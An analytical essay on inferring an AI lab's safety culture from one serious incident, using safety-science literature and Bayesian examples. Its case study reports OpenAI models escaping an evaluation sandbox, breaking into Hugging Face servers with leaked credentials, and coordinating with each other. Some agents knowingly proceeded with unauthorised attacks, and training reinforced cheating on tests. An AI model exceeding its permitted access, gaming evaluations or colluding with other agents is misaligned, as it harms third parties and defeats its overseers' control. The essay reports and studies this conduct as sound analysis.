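# Can a lab's safety culture be inferred from a single serious incident?

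## What is a safety culture, and what would it mean to infer one?

A safety culture is the set of shared priorities, assumptions and habits that determine how an organisation treats danger when nobody is checking. The idea comes from nuclear power and is now also used in oil refining, aviation and medicine. People who follow artificial intelligence tend to apply it to labs, the companies that develop the most capable AI models, after a serious incident, one that caused or nearly caused significant harm or a loss of control over a system. In July 2026, for example, OpenAI models under test broke into the systems of the AI platform Hugging Face. Inferring a lab's safety culture from such an incident means claiming to know from a single event how people at the lab behave the rest of the time.

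### Where the term comes from

On 26 April 1986, a test at the fourth unit of the Chernobyl nuclear power plant in Soviet Ukraine ended in the destruction of the reactor. The International Nuclear Safety Advisory Group (INSAG), which advises the head of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), heard the Soviet account in Vienna that August and published its findings in September in a report known as INSAG-1. Reiman and Rollenhagen (2017) recount in *Safety Culture* that the group found the root cause in "the so-called human element" and called on plants to create and maintain a "nuclear safety culture". The group offered little explanation of what such a culture was.

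The definition followed five years later, in the IAEA's *Safety Culture* (1991), also known as INSAG-4. Safety culture there is an "assembly of characteristics and attitudes in organizations and individuals" which ensures that safety issues at a nuclear plant get, "as an overriding priority", the "attention warranted by their significance". (Reiman and Rollenhagen date this wording to 1986, but the IAEA's director general wrote in the 1991 foreword that the earlier reports had left the meaning open.)

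INSAG held that attitudes are intangible but leave tangible traces, and that assessors need ways to use those traces to test the underlying attitudes. It also tied a plant's safety record to its culture only "in the long term". The definition can make inference look easier than it is, because it describes attitudes by their result. After any serious incident, someone could conclude that the culture was poor just because some issue got too little attention.

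The IAEA's *The Chernobyl Accident* (1992), or INSAG-7, corrected INSAG's first attempt by withdrawing several claims of rule violations that Soviet experts had made in 1986. No rule had forbidden continuous running below 700 megawatts of thermal power, no document had forbidden using all eight coolant pumps at once, and the chief engineer had approved switching off the emergency cooling system. The Soviet presenters in Vienna had also not mentioned a design fault in the control rods that could add to the reaction at the moment of shutdown. INSAG shifted much of its emphasis from the operators to the design, but it kept its verdict on the safety culture and extended it from one plant to the whole Soviet nuclear industry, including regulators.

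A verdict that doesn't change when part of its evidence is withdrawn deserves some suspicion, because it may be too vague for any evidence to overturn. In this case, INSAG had also found a different kind of evidence. The rod fault had been discovered at the Ignalina plant in 1983. The chief engineering organisation told other plants that it meant to restrict how far operators could withdraw the rods, but it never did. This failure to address a known danger for three years is better evidence of the industry's habits than the operators' conduct on the night of the accident.

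### Climate, policy and management system

Written policy, the safety management system and the safety climate are often mistaken for safety culture. Imagine a lab with a rule that no model may have internet access during an evaluation (a test of what a model can do or tends to do) unless a security reviewer has signed the request. The rule in the handbook is the written policy. The request form, the reviewer, the access log and the quarterly audit are part of the safety management system. If someone asks staff this month whether the rule matters, their answers describe the safety climate. The culture shows in whether an engineer who knows how to switch the access on does so without approval at eleven at night, when the reviewer is asleep and the results are due in the morning.

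Climate is the easiest of these to confuse with culture, since researchers have studied both with questionnaires. Reiman and Rollenhagen treat climate as the surface of a culture at a given moment, and culture as the more stable and tacit part. In *Perspectives on safety culture*, Glendon and Stanton describe a climate survey as a snapshot of selected aspects of culture, and say that a researcher who uses only a psychometric scale is measuring climate. They describe an industrial organisation whose staff filled in a 58-item questionnaire in 1994 and again in 1997. Ratings improved on seven of its eight scales. The improvement was statistically significant, but it doesn't show whether the staff's deeper assumptions had changed. If a lab responds to criticism after an incident with a survey in which staff rate safety highly, that survey is evidence about its climate.

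The management system is harder to separate from culture, and the IAEA does not fully separate them. *Management of Operational Safety in Nuclear Power Plants* (IAEA, 1999) defines the system as the arrangements an organisation makes to manage safety, promote a strong safety culture and perform well, such as work permits, reviews of changes to the plant and safety committees. INSAG counted these arrangements as the structural side of culture. The psychologist James Reason made a more useful distinction in *Achieving a safe culture* (1998), between culture as something an organisation *is* (what its members believe and value) and culture as something it *has* (structures, controls, policies). He added that managers can change the second far more easily.

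Outsiders mostly see what a lab has, such as its safety framework and committees. Hudson, in *Safety Management and Safety Culture*, warns that no management system, however thorough, guarantees sustained performance without a culture that supports it. INSAG found that Soviet regulations had contained many of the requirements of a safety culture, but nobody enforced them. The IAEA later cautioned assessors that even comprehensive checks of equipment, documents and procedures might not reveal how strong a culture was.

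### What lies under the visible surface

The usual map of the hidden part comes from Edgar Schein, who wrote about organisational culture in general and who, as Reiman and Rollenhagen note, is very critical of the term "safety culture". Schein (2010), in *Organizational Culture and Leadership*, separates three levels:

- Visible practices, which he calls artifacts. At a lab these would include the alert dashboard, the on-call rota, the published safety framework, and what an engineer actually does with an alert.
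- Stated values, such as a promise to delay a release if an evaluation turns up something worrying.
- Unspoken assumptions. An example would be the belief that the test environment has always held, so an alert from inside it must be a false alarm. Nobody would write this down, because nobody at the lab would think of it as an opinion.

Assumptions of this kind grow out of success. Someone proposes a way of doing things, it keeps working, and people eventually forget that it was ever a proposal.

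An incident consists of observed behaviour and its effects, which puts it at the level of artifacts, which Schein considers easy to observe but very hard to decipher. The Egyptians and the Maya both built pyramids, for example, but the Egyptians used them as tombs and the Maya used them as both tombs and temples. Schein calls it "especially dangerous" to infer deeper assumptions from artifacts alone, because observers interpret them through their own reactions. Someone who equates informality with idleness will judge a loose organisation inefficient. Similarly, a critic who already believes that labs race each other will interpret a closed alert as a sign of haste.

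Schein's remedy is to live in the group for long enough or to question insiders. nuclearsafety.info's *Nuclear Safety Culture* also quotes his advice to look for conflicts between what people do and what their leaders profess, and then to ask what drives the behavior. His example is Hewlett-Packard, which professed teamwork while engineers in its computer division learned they had to be competitive and political to get ahead.

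Reason's account is more practical and gives an investigator more to look for. In his view, a safety culture is in most important respects an informed culture, where the people who run the system have current knowledge of what could make it fail. GAIN's *A Roadmap to a Just Culture* (2004), a guide from an international aviation network, sets out the parts, the first of which is trust. In a just culture, people can safely admit mistakes and know where the line is between acceptable and unacceptable conduct. A lab researcher who accidentally left a test machine online would keep her job, while a colleague who switched off the logging to hide an unapproved experiment would not. In the guide's foreword, Reason reports that aviation organisations that drew such a line judged only about one in ten of the actions behind bad events to be culpable.

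That trust allows a reporting culture to form, in which people report errors and near misses. The researcher tells the security team about the machine even though no harm resulted. A learning culture needs the will and the competence to act on such reports. After the third one, for example, the lab rebuilds its test network instead of sending a reminder. A flexible culture lets authority move to the people nearest the danger, so an on-call engineer can stop a run at night without waiting for a vice-president. The result is an informed culture, in which the head of evaluations can list the known holes in each test environment at any time.

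Reason also supplied the best argument for inferring culture from an accident. Well-defended systems have many layers of protection, each with gaps, and harm gets through only when the gaps line up. He argued that only culture is widespread enough to open gaps in every layer and leave them uncorrected. An incident that passed through four separate defences would then be stronger evidence of a cultural problem than one that passed through a single defence. The argument is weaker where the layers are less separate than they look. If a lab's test network, monitoring and emergency stop all depend on the permissions of one account, a single mistake can open gaps in all three. Reason accepted that some gaps go unnoticed even in an excellent culture, but he believed the crucial difference lies in what an organisation does about the weaknesses it already knows of.

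### Four claims that one incident may have to support

Someone who says after an incident that a lab has a poor safety culture may have evidence for any of four claims, each of which asserts more than the one before it:

1. A safeguard failed.
2. A practice was deficient.
3. The deficiency was usual in the organisation.
4. Shared priorities produced it.

An invented case shows how much they differ. At 2.40 one morning, a lab's monitoring software alerts the duty engineer that a model under evaluation has connected to an outside server. The engineer closes the alert without taking action. By breakfast, the model has copied files from another company's machines.

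Investigators can establish that a safeguard failed almost entirely from the record. The logs have to show that the alert came before the harm and concerned the right connection, and that stopping the run at 2.40 would have prevented the copying. If a firewall should have blocked the connection anyway, it failed too, and its failure may matter more. Even this step can go wrong, as it did in Vienna in 1986, when the experts worked from an account that left out the fault in the control rods.

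To call the practice deficient, an investigator needs to know what the engineer could see, what the instructions were and what else was happening at the time. Reason gives the example of three aircraft technicians who all miss the same kind of crack in a fuselage. The first uses a work stand and bright lights, as the airline requires, and still misses it. The second walks underneath with a torch to save himself trouble. The third uses a torch only because the stand is broken, there are no strong lights, the shift is short-handed and the aircraft is about to leave. The duty engineer could have been in any of these positions. He may have checked the connection properly and found it wrongly listed as approved. He may have closed the alert unread. Or he may have had three hundred alerts that night and no authority to pause the run. The log entry would be the same in all three cases, though in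 the first case the engineer's practice was sound.

Aviation investigators use a substitution test. They imagine a colleague with similar training and experience in the same position, seeing events as they unfolded, and ask whether that person would have acted differently. If the answer is "probably not", blaming the individual serves no purpose. The same answer is also relevant to culture, because an act that any colleague would have repeated is unlikely to be one person's lapse. It is a reason to look for a shared habit, though it does not establish that one exists.

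Judging whether the deficiency was usual requires looking at all similar alerts, including the hundreds on other nights that came to nothing. The relevant facts are how many the staff closed without action, how quickly, and how many different people did so. If eleven engineers had closed 412 of the last 430 such alerts within a minute, that would establish that the deficiency was usual for their team. It would be wrong to call it usual if ten of the eleven routinely escalated such alerts.

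Investigating one incident would still leave the rest of the lab unexamined. Reiman and Rollenhagen describe organisations as a mix of subcultures, which may follow profession more closely than the organisation chart. They cite the panel that reviewed the oil company BP after the explosion at its Texas City refinery, which found a separate safety culture at each of BP's five US refineries and significant problems at all five. An investigation of Texas City alone could not have found this. INSAG generalised more readily from Chernobyl, writing that "it may be assumed" that local practices were typical of Soviet plants. It could point to earlier events at other reactors, but it still worded the claim as an assumption.

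The claim about shared priorities is a claim about causes. A team may close alerts by habit because the software is bad, nobody has explained the hazard, or a supplier set the threshold too low. To trace the habit to priorities, an investigator has to find occasions when people put something else ahead of safety. This means finding out whether anyone asked for time to fix the alert queue, who refused, and what the team worked on instead. INSAG's questions for nuclear plants are also useful here, such as whether staff follow procedures when quicker methods are available, and whether anyone can name a promotion that depended on a candidate's attitude to safety. The answers are in planning documents, messages and interviews, mostly from well before the night in question.

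Even with such material, careful people disagree. After the space shuttle *Challenger* was lost in 1986, a presidential commission accused NASA of letting cost and schedule override safety. The sociologist Diane Vaughan, whose study Reiman and Rollenhagen summarise, concluded that safety had remained a priority for staff in the field, who experienced the launch schedule as a matter of workload. But their sense of what was normal had changed. Small departures from expectation had done no visible harm, so people stopped treating them as warnings, a process Vaughan named the normalisation of deviance. In her account, the staff did not see the trade-off that the commission thought managers had made badly.

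The difference between an ordinary deficiency and one rooted in shared priorities matters in practice. If the only problem is bad software, engineers can solve it by repairing the alert queue. If people neglected the queue because they put launches first, the repaired queue will work, but the next failure will come from something else that nobody had time for, possibly in an unrelated team.

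## How was the Hugging Face incident read as a sign of OpenAI's culture?

Within days of the Hugging Face incident, people were drawing conclusions about OpenAI, about a month before the company published a full account. Some claimed only that a safeguard had failed, while others said the company had its priorities wrong. They also relied on different kinds of evidence, and several of the harshest judgments were based little on the incident.

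### The incident in outline

In early July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could hack. The test, ExploitGym, has 898 tasks, each of which requires a model to exploit a software flaw to retrieve a hidden answer. To measure the models' full ability, OpenAI ran them without some of the safeguards on its public products, according to its report *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). Most of the trouble came from a research model that the company never intended to release. A second model, GPT-5.6 Sol, played a smaller part.

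The models got out of their isolated test environment and onto the open internet, where they looked for answers to the test. On 9 July, an agent (a model that carries out a long series of actions by itself) broke into an application run by a customer of the cloud company Modal, but found nothing useful there. The next day, another agent found the credentials of 14 Hugging Face users in a public dataset and shared them with other agents. OpenAI later established that between 11 and 13 July, agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers, downloaded four private code repositories and obtained passwords and a limited amount of internal data.

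Hugging Face detected the intrusion itself, with monitoring software that uses a language model to separate real alarms from noise. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, described a weekend-long attack by an autonomous system of AI agents that left more than 17,000 recorded events. Hugging Face had reported the attack to law enforcement but did not yet know whose model was responsible. OpenAI's own monitoring raised an alert on 19 July, six days after the attack on Hugging Face had ended. OpenAI connected the alert to the attack on 20 July and disclosed its role on 21 July.

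The earliest judgements were based on few facts. Booth (2026), in *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model*, noted on 24 July that the public did not know how long the agents had run, whether they had worked together or what instructions they had received. Booth also reported that the stolen information had helped the models score higher, but OpenAI concluded in August that the break-in had not improved their scores.

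### The dispute over the word "rogue"

Much of the first coverage presented the models as the culprits, including The Philadelphia Inquirer's *OpenAI blamed a hacking event on its AI models going rogue* (2026). If the models simply went rogue, the lab's habits had little to do with the incident.

Heidy Khlaaf, the chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, objects to that framing. She told Booth that sandboxes, the enclosed software environments in which labs test models, are "notoriously insecure", and that this one was not truly sealed because the models could connect to a service for downloading software. Khlaaf once worked for OpenAI as a contractor and has audited systems of the kind used in nuclear plants, where operators often physically disconnect computers from the internet. She makes the first two of the four claims, that a safeguard failed and that the practice of relying on it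 was deficient, and she bases them on the event and on her knowledge of other industries. When she contrasts the nuclear industry's idea of safety with that of big technology companies, she is criticising a whole industry, so the remark doesn't distinguish OpenAI from its competitors.

In The Next Web's *The AI that hacked Hugging Face keeps looking less like a mastermind*, other security researchers call the attack loud, say it used old techniques and argue that defenders should have stopped it. The claim that it was loud has held up well. OpenAI estimated in August that its current monitoring system would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach if it had been running on these tests. But the agents also exploited several flaws that nobody had known about, so the claim about old techniques has not held up well.

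The "rogue" account is still partly right. OpenAI's records show that agents in the same environment behaved differently. Some noted in their reasoning that attacking Hugging Face was probably unauthorised and went ahead anyway, while others came across the same plans and refused to join in. Weak containment can't explain that difference. But during one of the training runs behind the main model, attempts to cheat by probing the test equipment became more common, and the training reinforced them. Scientific American's *The real danger in OpenAI’s Hugging Face hack* describes an agent that pursued its objective far beyond what researchers intended, which fits these findings better than a machine in revolt. Blaming the model therefore still raises questions about the lab's practices, in training as well as in containment.

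A more charitable view is that containment has become very hard for anyone. An anonymous OpenAI staff member told Booth that nobody could patch every hole a creative AI might find. Peter Wildeford, head of policy at the AI Policy Network, warned that even best practices might not be good enough. If they are right, an escape alone is weak evidence of deficient practices. But the difficulty of containment would not excuse a failure to monitor the tests, and the same staff member said that OpenAI ran evaluations on a separate system that it did not monitor by default.

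### Disclosure as a good sign

Some people took OpenAI's prompt disclosure as a point in its favour. The company had no legal duty to disclose the incident. Booth reports that state laws in California and New York require labs to disclose only incidents that risk more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage. Alex Bores, the New York legislator who sponsored his state's law, was glad that OpenAI had come forward but said the law should not have given it a choice. He also said OpenAI had lobbied against the stricter version of the bill. David Krueger, an AI safety researcher, rejected the idea that the disclosure was a good sign.

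There are reasons to side with Krueger. By 21 July, Hugging Face had already published an account, reported the attack and reconstructed much of what the agents did. OpenAI had to consider that someone else might trace the attack back to it, so even a lab with a poor safety culture might well have disclosed the attack.

A less well-known disclosure is better evidence of openness, because Hugging Face's announcement had not forced OpenAI to make it. According to Booth, OpenAI revealed on 20 July that it had shut down another internal deployment after finding that a model had escaped its sandbox. But a lab can be open about its failures and still not be careful enough to prevent them.

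### OpenAI's own reading

OpenAI has described the incident as a rare confluence of events, which it listed in its August account. The models tried to cheat and persisted with tasks that seemed impossible. Of the tasks that agents discussed with one another during the attack, 93% came from a set of 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved. Agents that should have worked separately found ways to exchange messages and adopted one another's goals. OpenAI had not extended the safeguards on its products to all of its internal tests, and its staff had responded weakly to early warning signs. The company called the incident a "warning shot" and wrote that it "should never have occurred".

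This concedes the first two claims, and arguably the third for internal testing. OpenAI had never run the monitors on these evaluations, and an arrangement that covers a whole series of tests is closer to a usual practice than to a slip on the night of the attack. The company did not explain why people had set things up that way, which is the subject of the fourth claim.

Calling an incident a rare confluence is reassuring only if its causes are independent. Suppose four things have to go wrong for a model to attack another company, and each goes wrong one time in ten. All four will go wrong together once in 10,000 times if they are independent, but one time in ten if a single habit causes them all.

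Some of the causes OpenAI listed do look related. The tests lacked the instructions, safety filters and monitoring that protect OpenAI's customers, possibly because staff assumed that a model in a sandbox needed less protection than one in public use. When OpenAI later repeated ExploitGym with ChatGPT's standard instructions and software, it found that models could become more than 100 times less likely to attack the surrounding infrastructure. But establishing that staff shared this assumption about sandboxes would take interviews or planning documents, which the incident doesn't provide.

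### Staff accounts of a rush to ship

In August, WIRED quoted staff who blamed the incident on the rush to ship. The magazine also reported that the incident had prompted OpenAI to re-evaluate its internal safety culture. The staff were making the fourth claim, because blaming the rush implies that people put release dates ahead of safety. The evidence for this claim is testimony from insiders.

The following month, Frenkel, Volz and Freedman (2026) reported in *OpenAI Ignored Employees Who Warned It Wasn’t Doing Enough About Security* that when two employees raised concerns about monitoring, executives replied that tests had to move quickly so that models could come out on time. If the report is accurate, it is stronger evidence about OpenAI's priorities than anything in the server logs, because it shows executives choosing speed after hearing those concerns.

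The rush is hard to connect to the attack because OpenAI had no plans to release the model that did most of the damage. Deadlines may still have contributed, for example if the same engineers and test systems also served models that were about to launch, but that claim needs its own evidence.

Outsiders reached similar conclusions for different reasons. Joshua Saxe, the chief technology officer of the security firm Abundant Security, told Frenkel and her colleagues that OpenAI's security was "about what you'd expect" from a research lab that had grown very fast and focused on beating its competitors. Saxe could have held this general view of fast-growing companies before the incident. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, said the problem was in some sense "OpenAI-specific" and blamed very bad security and sloppy training practices.

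Clément Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, told Fortune (2026) that he did not understand why the leading labs failed to analyse their agents' logs, a step he considers elementary. His company was the victim of the incident, and he had asked OpenAI to release those logs with the sensitive parts removed. If he is right about the other labs, they share OpenAI's poor monitoring, so it can't show that OpenAI's culture is worse than theirs.

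Accounts from insiders differ. Korbak, Wang and Balesni write in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own* that until OpenAI dismissed them, safety staff could raise concerns and disagree openly. Two of the three had helped investigate the incident. Their account is compatible with the one in the *New York Times*, because employees may have been free to object without executives having to change course. In Reason's terms, OpenAI would then have had a reporting culture but a weak learning culture.

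### David Robinson's essay

On 3 October, *The Atlantic* published "I Quit OpenAI Because Its Culture Is Broken" by David Robinson. He had spent three and a half years at the company, where he helped draft its framework for managing severe risks and oversaw the safety reports for 12 major launches, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI safety employee quits, says ‘time for trial and error is over’*.

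Robinson's argument starts from what OpenAI calls iterative deployment, the method behind its success, in which the company releases a system, watches for problems and then strengthens the safeguards. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Safety Lead Quits, Warns Company's Culture Is ‘Broken’* quotes him as saying that this "guarantees periodic failures". He said in a WBOI radio interview, *Ex-OpenAI safety lead David Robinson warns of 'broken' tech culture* (2026), that the method had worked well for chatbots but that agents acting in the world need much more rigour and redundancy. He argues that failures become more serious as models become more capable, and that eventually one might be irreversible. He therefore wants labs to work more like nuclear plants or airports, where a tired mechanic can tick the wrong box without causing a disaster.

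This is a claim about shared assumptions, the level of culture that Schein thought hardest to see. Mint's *‘No place to grow artificial minds’* quotes Robinson on the "unimpeded optimism" of people who expect to solve problems as they arise, and who have succeeded through "extreme confidence". He also writes that his former colleagues "try to make good choices", in a passage that appears in Drudge Retort's *AI Safety Employee Quits, Calls for Nuclear-Level Safeguards*, and he does not accuse them of bad faith. His diagnosis is closer to Vaughan's account of NASA than to the presidential commission's, because he and Vaughan both describe decent people working hard under expectations that no longer fit the danger.

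The essay draws on more than the Hugging Face incident. The summary in Globes' *בכיר נוסף עוזב את OpenAI ומזהיר* mentions two others. In one, an OpenAI model in training got around limits on its internet access, and the monitoring system alerted staff but did not automatically shut the model down, although it should have. The other happened at Anthropic, where faulty settings had disabled some safeguards.

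Robinson mostly reasons from OpenAI's culture to the incidents. He describes habits he saw over several years and uses them to explain why things went wrong. Without the attack on Hugging Face, he would lack his best-known example, but most of his argument would remain.

The strength of Robinson's argument depends largely on what he was in a position to see. He oversaw safety reports for a dozen launches, so he knows a lot about how the company behaves before a launch. He may have known less about how research teams set up their tests, which is where this incident began. The incident is also an awkward example of iterative deployment, because that method means learning from systems in public use, and the main model here was not publicly available. It fits better if Robinson is criticizing a wider habit of waiting for things to break before fixing them.

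It is also unclear whose culture is broken. Robinson's title names OpenAI, but in the Globes summary he treats the incidents as products of a fast and flexible way of working, not necessarily as exceptional lapses by one company. He also writes about wisdom that Silicon Valley lacks. An industry-wide culture might explain why labs have such incidents, but not why this one happened at OpenAI.

In reply, OpenAI said it was working more with outside evaluators and improving its real-time monitoring. A spokesperson added that "we pause training or hold back models when we need to slow down". Pausing is evidence about priorities because it is expensive, and OpenAI did pause some of its training after the incident. But Robinson complains that the company learns what to fix by failing, so he would predict a pause after a failure. A pause before July, over a danger that no incident had yet confirmed,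 would be better evidence against his view.

In one sentence of the essay, Robinson does infer culture from events, writing that an environment "where things like this can happen" is no place to grow minds that might become smarter than people. Taken literally, this would rule out almost any organisation, since serious incidents can happen in careful ones too. To support the inference, Robinson would need to compare how often such incidents happen in careless and careful labs, which the essay does not do.

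## How far should one incident change an estimate of a lab's culture?

Nobody knows how often serious incidents happen at careful labs and at careless ones. Invented figures can still show how much one incident should change an estimate of a lab's culture, and which unknown facts would affect the answer most.

### A worked example

Bayes' rule is the standard way to update an estimate, and it is easiest to use with odds. A 30% chance that a lab has a poor safety culture is the same as odds of 0.3 to 0.7, or about 0.43. When new evidence arrives, the rule is:

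odds afterwards = odds beforehand × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is how many times more probable the evidence is if the culture is poor than if it is sound. Evidence with a ratio of 1 does not change the estimate.

Suppose there are only two kinds of lab. (All the figures in this example are invented.) Labs with a sound culture have one serious incident a decade on average, and labs with a poor culture have three. Someone who knows little about a particular lab gives it a 30% chance of having a poor culture, and then the lab has a serious incident.

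If incidents occur at random at a steady average rate, the number in a year follows a Poisson distribution, and the chance of at least one is 1 − e^(−rate). That chance is 9.5% for a sound lab and 25.9% for a poor one, so the likelihood ratio is about 2.7. The odds of a poor culture rise from 0.43 to 1.17, a probability of about 54%, which makes a poor culture only slightly more likely than a sound one.

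A year without an incident has a likelihood ratio of 0.82 and lowers the estimate only from 30% to about 26%. It would take five quiet years to cancel the effect of one incident, so a lab that points to a clean year offers little evidence.

Now suppose an auditor finds that staff in another department regularly skipped security reviews, and suppose this is five times as likely at a lab with a poor culture as at one with a sound culture. Multiplying the odds by five raises them from 1.17 to 5.8, and the estimate rises from 54% to about 85%. But this multiplication is correct only if the finding is independent of the incident among labs with the same kind of culture. Among labs with a sound culture, those that have had an incident must be no more likely than the others to skip reviews, and the same must hold among labs with a poor culture.

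The result also depends on the starting estimate:

| Chance of a poor culture beforehand | After a quiet year | After an incident | After an incident and the audit finding |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 8% | 23% | 60% |
| 30% | 26% | 54% | 85% |
| 60% | 55% | 80% | 95% |

Two people can therefore agree on every fact about an incident, reason correctly, and still end up at 23% and 80% because they had different views of the lab beforehand. *Cognitive Reactions to Rare Events* identifies the content and strength of prior beliefs as the most important influence on how people react to rare events. So it is worth asking anyone with a firm view of OpenAI's culture what they would have said about it in June 2026.

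The threefold gap between the two kinds of lab is a guess, and real gaps can be much wider. Reason (1997) reports that in 1995 the risk of being in a fatal accident varied by a factor of 42 across the world's airlines, from 1 in 260,000 at the worst to 1 in 11 million at the best. Those are the extremes, and culture is unlikely to explain the whole difference. But even if a poor lab had 42 times as many incidents as a sound one, the likelihood ratio in the example would only be about 10, because nearly one sound lab in ten would also have an incident in a given year. The estimate would then rise from 30% to 82%. If sound labs had only one incident a century, the ratio would be about 34 and the estimate would reach 94%.

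How far one incident should change the estimate depends heavily on how rare such incidents are at well-run labs. The closest measurable substitute is the base rate, which is how often incidents happen across comparable organisations, and estimating it requires counts from several labs.

### Exposure and disclosure

The example assumed that both kinds of lab do the same amount of risky work. Suppose each runs 100 risky tests a year, and a sound lab has one incident per 1,000 tests while a poor lab has three. If the sound lab runs 300 tests instead, it will average 0.3 incidents a year, the same as the poor lab. The likelihood ratio falls to 1, and an incident gives no reason to change the 30% estimate. The sound lab still has a third as many incidents per test, but the difference doesn't show up in yearly incident counts.

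Exposure is the amount of risky activity in which an incident could have occurred. Dulac, Marais and Leveson (2011) argue in *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* that the proper way to compare organisations is by their accident rates for a particular activity over a common period. Landing on an aircraft carrier, for instance, has a relatively high accident rate, although researchers often cite carriers as models of reliability.

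American employers measure exposure to injury in worker-hours, but AI has no standard equivalent. A lab could count tests, the hours agents run, or the hours they run with some route to the internet, and it might look careful on one measure and careless on another. The test behind the Hugging Face incident was especially risky because OpenAI had asked capable models to hack and had removed some of their safeguards. A lab that never ran such a test could not have had this incident, but it would also know less about what its models could do.

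But correcting for exposure can go too far, because a lab chooses much of its own exposure. If managers triple the number of risky tests to meet a launch date, the extra tests are evidence about their priorities, and dividing incidents by the total number of tests would hide that evidence. A fair correction would count only the tests a careful lab would also have run.

Disclosure can distort the evidence just as badly. Suppose sound labs disclose 90% of their incidents and poor labs disclose 30%. The public will then hear of 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09 incidents a year from a sound lab and 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09 from a poor one, so neither a disclosed incident nor a year of silence should change the public's estimate of a lab's culture. If poor labs disclosed only 10%, a disclosed incident would lower the probability that the lab's culture is poor from 30% to about 13%.

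A lab can unintentionally keep an incident from the public by failing to notice it. OpenAI's monitoring raised an alert six days after the attack on Hugging Face ended. With a less watchful victim, the attack might have gone unnoticed for much longer.

How an incident came to light affects how much it should count. The public would have heard about the July attack from Hugging Face even if OpenAI had said nothing, but might never have heard about the other sandbox escape. Counting that escape against OpenAI, while giving the benefit of the doubt to a competitor that discloses nothing, would penalise openness.

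### The range of rates that fit one event

We can also drop the two kinds of lab and estimate which incident rates are compatible with seeing one incident in a year. McMaster University's *Confidence Intervals for the Mean of a Poisson Distribution* gives the exact 95% limits as 0.0253 and 5.5716. A lab would have a 2.5% chance of at least one incident in the year at the lower rate, and a 2.5% chance of one or none at the upper rate. The evidence is therefore reasonably compatible with any rate from about one incident every 40 years to more than five a year.

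The upper limit is about 220 times the lower one, and the invented rates of 0.1 and 0.3 both fall well within that range. For a lab with no incidents in the year, the limits are 0 and about 3.7, so most of its range overlaps with the range for the lab that had one incident.

The building industry has tried for decades to judge safety from injury counts, with far more data. In *The Statistical Invalidity of TRIR as a Measure of Safety Performance*, Hallowell, Quashne and colleagues (2020) studied the total recordable incident rate. This is the number of injuries needing more than first aid per 200,000 worker-hours, or about a year's work for 100 full-time employees. Using 17 years of internal data from construction companies, they found that the injuries were almost entirely random.

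In an invented example, one company has 7 injuries in 980,000 worker-hours and another has 24 in 6 million. Their rates are 1.4 and 0.8 injuries per 200,000 worker-hours, so the second looks nearly twice as safe, but the difference is not statistically significant, even with 31 injuries between them. To report a rate of 1.0 to a precision of 0.1, a company would need about 300 million worker-hours, or about 1,500 injuries at that rate. No lab is likely to have that many serious incidents to count.

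Another example from Hallowell and colleagues is closer to the position of a young AI lab. A new contractor has an injury in its first 1,000 hours of work, which gives it a rate of 200 injuries per 200,000 hours, more than 50 times the industry average. They conclude that the firm has worked too few hours for the rate to be meaningful.

That is slightly too strong, because the whole interval they calculate, from 35 to over 1,100, is above the average. The better reason for caution is that the firm attracts attention only because of its injury. At the average rate, about one new contractor in 50 would have an injury that early, and nobody calculates a rate for the other 49.

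People notice AI labs in the same way. If five labs were all sound and each averaged 0.1 serious incidents a year, the chance of an incident at one or more of them would be 39% in any given year and 78% over three years. An incident somewhere would be no surprise even if every lab were careful. It would still count against the lab that had it, by the same factor of 2.7 as before, but the news coverage would not increase that factor.

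### Severity and luck

The severity of an incident depends partly on things the organisation did not control, so a disastrous incident is not necessarily stronger evidence of a poor culture than a trivial one, though most people would treat it that way.

Reason's account of layered defences supplied the best argument for inferring culture from an accident, but he is much more cautious about outcomes in *In Search of Safety*. He argues there that chance plays a large part in accidents, so even the most resistant organisations can have bad ones and the most vulnerable can escape them for a time. To illustrate this, he compares two trays that someone keeps tilting, one with an egg balanced on an upturned bowl and the other with an egg inside a bowl. The first egg is far more likely to fall, but a big enough tilt will dislodge the second, and the first may survive for a while if the tilts are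 gentle. Where accidents have become very rare, as in aviation and nuclear power, he thinks that having one or having none "reveals very little" about how vulnerable an organisation is.

Luck affected how serious the July incident became. The agents gained nothing useful from the break-in at Modal's customer, but a day later one of them found the Hugging Face credentials in a public dataset. OpenAI's containment and monitoring were the same on both days. If the dataset had not contained those credentials, the attack might have been minor, but OpenAI's culture would have been the same.

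Under Bayes' rule, an incident's severity should change the estimate of a lab's culture only if incidents at poor labs are more likely to turn out badly than incidents at sound ones. Some aspects of severity meet this condition. How long an intrusion lasts depends on whether anyone is watching, which is plausibly related to culture, but what the intruder happens to find is unrelated to it. An investigator would do better to consider these separately than to react to the total damage, especially since knowing about the damage makes people judge the event more foreseeable than it was (hindsight bias).

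Small incidents are more common than severe ones, but they may be a poor substitute for them as evidence. Hallowell and colleagues found no discernible association between a company's rate of recordable injuries and its fatalities. The rate gives a cut that needs four stitches the same weight as a death, and omits near misses that could have killed someone. Reason values near misses because they reveal which defences failed and which held and, more importantly in his view, because they keep people from forgetting to be afraid of dangers they rarely experience. He also points out that analysing several incidents can show patterns of cause and effect that are rarely evident in a single case.

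### Accidents in well-run systems

The sociologist Charles Perrow gave a more radical reason for not blaming the organisation. He developed his theory after the accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979, about which he wrote, in a line quoted in *High reliability organizations* (2019), "The system caused the accident, not the operators". In his view, two properties of a system make accidents inevitable, or "normal":

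- Interactive complexity means that parts of the system can affect each other in ways that nobody planned and that operators can't see or quickly understand.
- Tight coupling means that a change in one part rapidly affects others, so there is little time to step in. PSNet's *Normal Accidents* describes it as a matter of processes that must finish within a certain time once someone has started them.

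In a system with both properties, small failures combine unpredictably and spread before anyone can respond. Adding safety devices may not help, because each one makes the system more complex. In 1966, part of the core of the Fermi reactor in Michigan melted after a piece of zirconium, added for extra safety, broke off and blocked the coolant. Perrow concluded that nobody should build such a system if its accidents would be catastrophic.

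If Perrow is right about AI labs, one incident is weak evidence about culture because careful labs will have incidents too. Suppose the technology itself causes 0.5 incidents a year at any lab, on top of the 0.1 or 0.3 in the original example. The likelihood ratio then drops from 2.7 to about 1.2, and an incident raises the estimate from 30% to only 34%.

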